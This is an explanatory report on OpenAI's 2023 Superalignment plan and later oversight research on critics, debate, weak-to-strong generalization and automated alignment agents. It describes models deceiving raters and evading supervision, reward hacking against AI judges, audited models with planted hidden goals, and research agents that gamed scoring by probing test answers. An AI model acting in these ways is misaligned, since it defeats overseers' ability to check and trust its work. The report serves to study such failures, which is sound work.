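# Jan Leike's 2023 IEEE Spectrum interview on OpenAI's Superalignment project

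## What Leike told IEEE Spectrum, and the plan behind it

"OpenAI's Moonshot: Solving the AI Alignment Problem" is an interview with the machine learning researcher Jan Leike about Superalignment, a team that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in July 2023. The team had four years to work out how to get AI systems to do what people intend when those systems are far more capable than people. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published the interview in late summer 2023. The interviewer, Eliza Strickland, manages the magazine's AI coverage and has a particular interest in alignment, according to her SXSW speaker biography, *Eliza Strickland*. The interview was online by 5 September 2023, when Abulafia (2023) linked to it in *OpenAI's Moonshot*.

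Leike was then OpenAI's head of alignment and led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. He had worked on an early version of ChatGPT's training method at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and later on ChatGPT itself and the alignment of GPT-4. TIME's 2024 profile *Jan Leike* describes the team as the most ambitious of OpenAI's three safety teams. By the time the profile appeared, OpenAI had disbanded the team and Leike had left. The Spectrum interview was not available for this report, so its account of Leike's position comes from the announcement he wrote with Sutskever and from two longer interviews he gave the same summer, to the podcasts AXRP and 80,000 Hours.

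### Alignment, and training on human ratings

Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend, even when they cannot easily check whether it has. Conventional software seldom poses this problem in the same form, because a programmer writes out the steps and can reread them. A large language model gets its behaviour from training. It first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which does not by itself make it helpful. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, might return a list of other things to explain to a six-year-old, because such lists are common enough on the web.

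OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the answers that human raters prefer. Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* that the company announced significant progress on alignment in January 2022. The progress was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF.

The method has several stages. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the model trains on those. It then produces several answers to each of a fresh batch of requests, and raters rank them. From the rankings the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

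P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, and if A leads by two points, it wins about 88% of the time. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

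Every step in that chain depends on what the raters liked. The reward model is trained to predict their preferences, whether or not the answers they preferred were right. For a recipe or a short summary, the answer raters prefer is usually right. But suppose the model writes two versions of a payment system, each ten thousand lines long, and one has neater comments and a subtle security hole. A rater who cannot find the hole picks the neater version. The reward model learns that preference, and training then pushes the language model towards code that looks safe. Hiring more raters does not help much if they all miss the same hole, because their mistakes do not average out. A more capable model also has more ways to please its raters without being right, including deceiving them.

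Leike told 80,000 Hours, the podcast of a careers advice organisation, that RLHF would not scale for this reason. He and Sutskever had already made the point in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the team, writing that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". They added in a footnote that other assumptions might also fail, including that a model's good behaviour in training carries over to its use after release, and that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. If the second assumption fails, the problem is worse than tired or ignorant raters. A model that can tell when people are grading it can behave well to get a good grade, and people would then learn little from the ratings about how it behaves when unobserved.

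### The plan of July 2023

In the announcement, published on 5 July 2023, Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, could arrive within the decade. They wrote that it could disempower humanity or even drive it extinct, and that nobody at the company had a way to control such a system.

OpenAI's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that carries out alignment research itself, rather than to find a solution directly. It would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work and align superintelligence in repeated rounds. Good alignment researchers were scarce in 2023, and training a new one takes years, while a company that has one working AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. The host of AXRP, a podcast on research into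 existential risk from AI, introduced the 2023 episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* by summing up the idea as building a trustworthy human-level researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. The plan depends heavily on that first researcher being trustworthy. People would have to align it more or less by themselves, and if it had aims of its own, it would be well placed to pass them on to every system it helped to align.

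The idea of using AI to advance alignment research was older than the Superalignment team. In its 2022 plan, *Our approach to alignment research*, OpenAI expected that it could probably build systems aligned enough to advance alignment research substantially, even without fundamentally new ideas. By July 2023, Leike and Sutskever were calling for scientific and technical breakthroughs. The two positions are consistent if existing methods are good enough to build the first automated researcher, which then makes the breakthroughs. But the 2023 announcement included several unproven methods for building that first researcher, which suggests that Leike and Sutskever had become less sure that existing methods would be enough.

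They divided the work into three steps.

1. **A training signal.** RLHF runs on human judgments, so it needs a substitute where people cannot judge. Part of the answer was scalable oversight: methods, usually AI assistance, that let people judge AI work too hard for them to judge alone. A second model might, for example, point out flaws in the first one's output for a person to check. The other part was generalization. However good the assistance, there will be tasks that nobody supervises, and the team wanted to understand and control what a model carries over to those from the tasks that somebody did supervise.

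2. **Validation.** Once there is a trained model, somebody has to find out whether the training worked. The team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour, for instance by having one model write large numbers of awkward requests for another, and also the search for problems in the model's internals. The second search is there because the first has a blind spot. Tests of behaviour only reach the situations that the tester, human or machine, thinks to try, and a model that recognises a test can pass it. Evidence from inside the network might show what the answers hide, but a network with billions of parameters is far too big for people to go through by hand, and so this work too would fall to AI.

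3. **Stress tests.** The team would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its own techniques caught the worst kinds of fault, rather as a laboratory slips contaminated samples into its queue to find out whether its technicians notice.

The first step produces a model, the second gives reasons to trust it, and the third gives reasons to trust the second. AI does much of the work throughout, which raises the worry that a person who relies on an untrustworthy assistant to help them judge may be worse off than without it. Leike's reply rests on a general claim he made to 80,000 Hours, that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, filling in a sudoku grid may take an hour, while checking it takes a minute. If alignment research is like that, people can leave the hard part to a machine and do the easier part themselves, with help from systems that need not be brilliant.

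The plan probably depends mainly on whether alignment research is like that. Some of it plainly is, since researchers can test whether a new method catches planted faults and can rerun a properly described experiment. It is much less clear for arguments that a method will keep working on systems nobody has built yet. There is no comparable way to check these arguments, and capable researchers who have read the same papers for years still disagree about which ones are good. If people can't resolve those disagreements now, they can hardly expect to when a machine produces thousands of such arguments.

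### What the team took on and what it left to others

The announcement limited Superalignment to the question of how to make systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT would continue elsewhere in OpenAI, as would work on misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and discrimination, and addiction and overreliance. Leike and Sutskever chose the word "superintelligence" over the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI at about the human level) to set a harder target. They were uncertain how fast the technology would advance over the next few years and preferred to aim at the more capable system.

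The division makes sense given the definition of alignment they used. A system that does exactly what its user intends is aligned with that user, so it will help a user who intends to commit fraud. That is misuse, which OpenAI left to other teams. The definition also leaves open whose intent counts when people want different things. OpenAI acknowledged related "sociotechnical problems" and was consulting experts from other disciplines so that its technical solutions would take wider human concerns into account. It also wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence would require new institutions for governance. The new team was responsible for neither job, so it could have fully achieved its own goals and still left many of the dangers of superintelligence in place.

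The remaining problem was, in the announcement's words, "fundamentally a machine learning problem", so Leike and Sutskever appealed to successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, telling them that the problem was tractable and that this was the time to switch. They gave three grounds for optimism: many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, measures of progress were getting more useful, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. The last was a change from earlier years, when people who worried about superintelligence had little to experiment on. Relying on it also meant assuming that a model weaker than its supervisors fails in similar ways to one stronger than its supervisors, which nobody could test directly in 2023.

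### Four years, and what would count as solved

The goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, by mid-2027, the date Leike also gave AXRP. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, but people who spoke to Fortune (2024) said it never kept that promise.

Leike and Sutskever called the goal incredibly ambitious and wrote that success was not guaranteed. They defined success in a footnote, which the trade publication Virtualization Review (2023) quoted on the day of the announcement. Under that definition, the team would have to find a solution and also persuade researchers in machine learning and AI safety, with evidence and arguments, that it works.

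This is an odd standard for an engineering project, though it is hard to think of a better one. There was no benchmark to pass, and there could hardly be one, because the system did not yet exist and a failed test on the real thing might come too late to help. Leike and Sutskever made the verdict depend on outsiders, which stops a company from simply declaring its own success. But they did not name the outsiders or specify how many had to agree, and in 2023 the machine learning and safety communities did not agree even on whether there was a problem. The standard is fairly loose if general reassurance is enough, rather than a demanding one that requires convincing the sceptics. Even a convinced community could be wrong.

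In the same footnote, Leike and Sutskever wrote that if the team could not reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions, they hoped its findings would let OpenAI and the wider community "plan appropriately". They did not say what that might involve. The phrase would naturally include delaying the system or not building it, but the announcement does not commit OpenAI to either.

### Aligning the next model

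Leike was blunter about how much he did not know in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Asked about aligning a system vastly smarter than people, he said, "I don't have an answer. I don't think anyone really has an answer." He added that perhaps nobody alive could solve that problem, but he did not think people fundamentally needed to. He thought they needed to align the next generation of model, which he called GPT-N+1, and that this was substantially easier.

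It is easier because the gap in ability is smaller. People who trust one model, GPT-N, can use it to help them supervise a somewhat better successor, and most of what they know about the old model will still apply to the new one. Once they trust GPT-N+1, they can use it to help supervise the generation after that. People only have to get the first step right and check that each later one has worked, instead of going from human ability to superintelligence in a single step.

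The argument resembles a proof by induction, except that each step is only probable. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, and the handovers are independent, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. So the steps have to be very reliable, or people need a way to notice a bad one and go back, which was the purpose of the validation and the stress tests. The steps also have to be small. If one round of training greatly increases ability, the next generation is no longer a slightly better version of a familiar system, and aligning it becomes hard again.

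One handover differs from the others because after it people can no longer check the work for mistakes themselves, even with help they understand, and have to depend on the chain of handovers. Leike later told a reporter, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet.

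## Using AI to help people check AI

In scalable oversight, a human still rates the model's outputs, as in RLHF, but with help from an AI assistant. The simplest assistant is a critique model, trained to point out flaws in another model's output.

In code review, one model writes a program, and the critique model reads it and lists suspected bugs, each attached to a particular passage. A person checks each claim and throws out the wrong ones. The person's verdict on the program then replaces the unaided rating in training, and reinforcement learning shifts the code-writing model towards programs that do well in this kind of review. The critique model does not have to be very reliable. Leike told 80,000 Hours that people can discard bad critiques, and that a good one sometimes points to a flaw they would have missed.

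In an invented example, a program contains 20 bugs, and a reviewer working alone finds 8. An AI critic flags 16 real bugs and raises 10 false alarms. The reviewer confirms 15 of the real bugs, mistakenly dismisses the other, and wrongly accepts one false alarm. If those 15 include the 8 the reviewer could find alone, the critic's help raises the share of bugs caught from 40% to 75%.

Training now penalises the code-writing model for 15 real bugs instead of 8, which is a much better signal. It also penalises one piece of sound code and still misses five bugs, four that the critic never flagged and one that the reviewer dismissed. A later model that wrote only bugs of those kinds would not be penalised. Leike worried that RLHF might teach a model "Don't write bugs that humans find" instead of "Don't write bugs". With the critic's help, the model might learn "don't write bugs that a person with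 this critic finds", which leaves fewer bugs but is still the wrong lesson.

The reviewer's mistakes also affect the critic's training. If developers reward the critic for every claim the reviewer confirms, it gets credit for 16 claims, one of them false, and none for the real bug the reviewer dismissed. Training then makes the critic better at finding bugs, but also better at convincing reviewers that there is a bug, whether or not one exists.

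### Debate, recursive reward modelling and decomposition

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to pick the right answer even to a question the judge couldn't answer alone.

Recursive reward modelling repeats the use of an AI critic over successive stages. People train an assistant to help with evaluation, use it to supervise a second system on a harder task, and then use that system to help supervise a third on an even harder task.

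Task decomposition breaks a job, or the evaluation of it, into pieces small enough for a person to check. It helps less when each piece is fine but the problem is in how they fit together.

In 2023 Leike had favourites among the proposals but wanted to try them all and measure which worked. A more recent variant, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), has the models cooperate instead of competing in a debate. Together they reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

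### Whether checking is easier than doing

All these methods rely on Leike's premise that evaluation is easier than generation. On the AXRP podcast, he gave the example of a smartphone, which is far easier to choose than to build, and pointed out that reviewing a scientific paper takes much less effort than doing the research.

One objection is that some work is hard to check even with help. Someone who buys a phone soon finds out whether the battery lasts, but not whether the chip contains a back door. In preliminary experiments, Leike's team asked people who could not program to find problems in code with the help of an AI assistant. This failed because the participants did not know what to ask the assistant. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, also worried that training might produce critiques that merely sound good, and that people who relied on them would get better at spotting things that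 only seem wrong.

Leike accepted that this was a serious concern, but replied that checking only has to be easier than doing the work, and that researchers can measure how often assisted people make mistakes. They can add a subtle flaw to an answer and see whether people find it more often with help than without. Nobody needs to know the perfect answer, because the researchers know which version they made worse. In a 2022 experiment of this kind, critiques from GPT-3.5 helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries.

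Leike also proposed measuring what he called the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers train one copy of a model to tell sound answers from flawed ones, and ask another copy to write critiques of the same answers. For example, if the first copy identifies 90% of the flawed answers but the critiques mention the flaw in only 60%, the model can detect many problems that it does not report. A small gap suggests that the model reports most of the flaws it can detect, but does not show how many it misses.

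This reply works well for flaws that someone can plant and describe, but less well for mistakes that neither people nor models would recognise, since nobody can plant those.

### The 2024 critic study

The Superalignment team tried the planted-flaw method on code, and OpenAI published the results in June 2024, a month after it dissolved the team. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, including Leike, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors could use an earlier critic and were supposed to check that it missed each new bug at least one time in three. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what was wrong with it. The team used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, with much the same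 RLHF method used to train ChatGPT.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each example. Raters preferred the model's critiques of this code to human ones more than 80% of the time. The result for naturally occurring bugs is less clear because the paper's abstract reports a 63% preference over human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports a 63% preference over ChatGPT's critiques.

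The critic also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who started from the critic's list and edited it, as in the division of labour Leike had described, caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's advantage a little, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

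The code samples were short, and planted bugs differ from the ones models produce on their own. Some raters made mistakes because they believed the critic's false reports. More importantly, McAleese and colleagues never trained a code-writing model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code, because that would have been too expensive. They assumed it would, and acknowledged that a critic with consistent biases could make the training worse.

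### Critics and debate in 2026

A team at Google DeepMind has since run the whole training loop, but with an AI judge instead of a person. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its solutions. Neither model had the answer key. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, attacking each solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes, so six votes for the solution earned the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

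Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small. Keeping accuracy high for longer matters more, because developers need a judge mainly when they have no answer key, and without an answer key they cannot tell when to stop training.

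The critic could also win for bad reasons. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques got longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left less room for good explanations.

A critic doesn't always help a weaker judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and compared debate with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed. In three pairs, debate made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic in those pairs was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought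 no measurable improvement, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

Recent evidence on human judges is encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. These were laypeople reading a few hundred words, and experts with more time might do better, but 58% accuracy is too low for an overseer. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due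 to chance.

Much stronger models still miss a lot when they review code without a person. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches, or proposed code changes, for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter tests and a further check. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted a smaller share at any setting. False alarms were much rarer, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of sound patches. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers. The sample consisted of mistakes that are hard to spot, and for 32 of the wrong patches, the failing test may have demanded more than the original request did, so some of the acceptances were arguably reasonable.

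AI critics now cost little to run and are often useful, but a critic's failure to find problems is weak evidence that the code is sound. It is also unclear which form of oversight suits agents working on long, open-ended tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank three methods for agents in commercial use: debate, recursive reward modelling and the supervision of individual reasoning steps.

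### When a model says it has good aims

An AI critic can help a person judge a piece of work. It is harder to judge whether the model that produced the work has the aims its developers intended. Asking the model provides little evidence. Raters like to hear that a model wants to help, so after RLHF a model with good aims and a deceptive one would probably both say that they want to help.

Behaviour is better evidence, but one clear case of a model deceiving its users is enough to show that something is wrong, while a long run of good behaviour shows much less. A model that misbehaves in 1% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So 300 clean results are fairly good evidence against a fault that common, but only if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, and a deceptive model may not. The UK AI Security Institute reported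 in December 2026 that frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

Looking inside a model might help because researchers can record every value in the network as it runs, and change any of them to see what happens, but the values are hard to understand. Leike described to 80,000 Hours how OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for some 300,000 neurons (the network's small computing units) in the older model GPT-2. One neuron responded to mentions of Canada, but most of the explanations were poor, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Deception is likely to be harder to find than mentions of a country. Leike thought that such methods might be neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but that any real insight would be useful as a check. He also warned against training a model to pass the check, which would probably make the check useless without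 fixing the model.

The stress tests in the Superalignment plan check whether such methods can find a fault that researchers have planted in a deliberately misaligned model. The planted fault should be harmless. In an AXRP interview, Leike suggested using a model that secretly aims to run a computer command that does nothing, and compared the exercise to hiring someone to steal a fake object to test a building's security.

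Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in *AuditBench* (2026). They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in four ways and trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

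The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied text openings for the model under investigation to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that examined the network's internals did worse overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. People may be better at this than Claude Haiku 4.5, since three out of four human teams found the hidden objective in a smaller 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues also describe.

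The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these a model that became misaligned by accident would resemble, so a good detection rate on planted faults may not carry over to real ones.

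## Using AI to do alignment research

The automated alignment researcher in the Superalignment plan would do the research itself and leave people to check the results, whereas a critique model helps people with the checking. Leike said on AXRP that AI would take over one kind of task after another, rather than replace one employee after another.

Leike divided the tasks into ordinary machine learning engineering, which means coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results, and deciding what to study, such as which experiment might improve scalable oversight or what to do after finishing a paper. He expected the AI industry to automate the engineering anyway, because companies need the same work to make their models more capable. His team would concentrate on automating the choice of research, which he thought especially valuable because experts disagreed so much about which directions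 were promising.

Leike wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of alignment research tasks. If people's time limits research, automating 90% of the work lets the same staff do ten times as much, and automating 99% lets them do a hundred times as much. This assumes that the remaining 1% doesn't grow, but part of it is checking results, and a hundred times as many results take a hundred times as long to check unless AI helps with that too.

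Leike also saw automation as a good way to keep pace with stronger models. He thought AI was reasonably likely to improve a lot from one week to the next at some point, as some game-playing systems had during training. Human researchers could not keep up, but automated ones might do thousands of years of work every week.

### Objections to the plan

A system that can do original alignment research has to be creative, be able to plan, and know how AI systems go wrong. Filan suggested to Leike that such a system might already be dangerous, in which case people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before using it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), welcomed the commitment of resources but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder.

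Leike replied that nobody knows in advance what order models will acquire skills in, but that researchers can measure those skills. They can test how well a model can keep up a lie or copy itself off the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps with research. The hope is that models will become useful before they become dangerous.

Leike also thought the automated researcher could do without long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiments for a paper, judge each result immediately and then combine the pieces. A researcher trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final outcomes, but Leike thought that was acceptable because it would not have to compete in the market. His argument is weaker if other companies are automating capabilities research at full strength, since alignment research then has to keep up with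 theirs.

Another objection is that an AI able to run alignment experiments can also run experiments on making AI more capable. Leike pointed out that training a much larger model takes months, during which alignment researchers can use the current one. He also argued that alignment has more to gain from automation because far fewer people work on it. This is true if AI adds the same amount of labour to both fields. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 10,000 on capabilities, and AI adds the equivalent of 10,000 people to each. Alignment grows from 1% of the size of capabilities research to about half. If AI instead makes everyone ten times as productive, it stays at 1%. The outcome depends largely on how companies divide their computing power between the two.

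Flawed research might also pass review. Leike described how a deceptive system could present its results so that people who adopted its methods would give it more power. He relied on people's ability to evaluate research and on tests that the team would keep out of training.

Honest mistakes could also get through. In a comment on Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a reader argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and a reviewer built on that model could easily miss them.

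### Weak-to-strong generalization

If people cannot fully judge the automated researcher's work, they will train it partly on wrong judgments. In December 2023, the Superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on what a model learns from a supervisor weaker than itself. The experiment used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

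The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. The large one was usually GPT-4 itself, and the small one performed at about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

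The team measured success by the performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between weak supervisor and fully trained strong model that weak supervision closes:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

For example, suppose the small model scores 60, the large model trained on its labels scores 72, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 80. The performance gap recovered is 12/20, or 0.6. A result of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

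Burns and colleagues reasoned that the result can be above 0 because a large model has already learned a lot from its initial training on text, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some ability to tell whether code follows the user's instructions, even if its supervisor sometimes gets this wrong. The risk is that the model learns to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

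The large models almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels.

The team used chess puzzles to test Leike's idea of aligning one generation of models at a time. Recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. The researchers therefore tried a chain with two intermediate models, each labelling data for the next one up, which worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. But in preliminary tests the chain helped only slightly on the language tasks, and not at all on reward modelling.

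Reward modelling, the part of the experiment closest to real RLHF, had the worst results. The large models usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

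The large models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy on reward modelling often rose early in training and then fell as the large model fitted the incorrect labels. Larger models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but this may not carry over to human supervisors. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes much more easily than those of a small model.

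The experiment may also be too easy because the training text already contained human-level answers to many similar tasks. A superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to draw on. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explores another possibility, that the gains come from the two models knowing different things. A model with 60% accuracy might then reach 75% by learning from one with 70%. To the extent this is right, the benefit should shrink for a model that already knows everything its supervisor does.

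### Giving the problem to Claude

The performance gap recovered is a single number that a computer can calculate, so weak-to-strong generalization is a convenient problem to automate. Leike, by then at Anthropic, worked on one attempt, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and chose its own experiments. The agents shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a separate server for scoring.

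The task was to predict which chat responses people preferred, using two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, with a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

One of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimated how likely each label was to be wrong by comparing the small model's confidence with the large model's own prediction. It corrected the labels accordingly, trained the large model on the corrected labels, and then repeated the process using the improved model's predictions.

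The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the agents had more working time, could invent new methods, and could submit as many predictions as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best, which partly selects for luck. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score changed, which revealed the correct answer.

There was more cheating on the mathematics and coding tasks that the researchers had set aside for later tests. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and after they patched the system, agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and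 disqualified such entries.

The honest methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic, the best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about twice the human result. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance in coding worse. The label-correcting method produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, because the model's initial predictions on that data were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting those predictions, so a better one might work. Still, the agents clearly found methods that suited particular models and data, and the 97% result is a poor guide to how well they would work elsewhere.

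### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the more practical job of training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed on each benchmark, then combined these fractions with a geometric mean. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, which discouraged agents from fixing one symptom and ignoring the rest.

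For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The chosen methods also did better than no treatment in almost all of the automated audits, in which another model generated new situations to provoke the bad behaviour.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven failures, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly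 150 attempts. Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than those that chose their own direction.

The models' scores on a test of following instructions fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The methods still passed the study's check for lost ability because the test samples were too small to reliably detect drops of that size. The monitors found less cheating than in the earlier study. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 was among the methods the study reported.

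A smaller experiment came closer to Leike's proposal to have one model help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tests.

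### Research without a reliable score

Agents in both studies could try hundreds of ideas because a computer scored each one. Much of alignment research cannot be scored this way. Even calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct answers, which nobody will have for work beyond human ability. Researchers can develop a method on problems with known answers and then apply it to problems without them, but they cannot use the same measure to check whether it still works.

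Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. Each test for these failures would take much longer than 30 minutes, so agents could try far fewer ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

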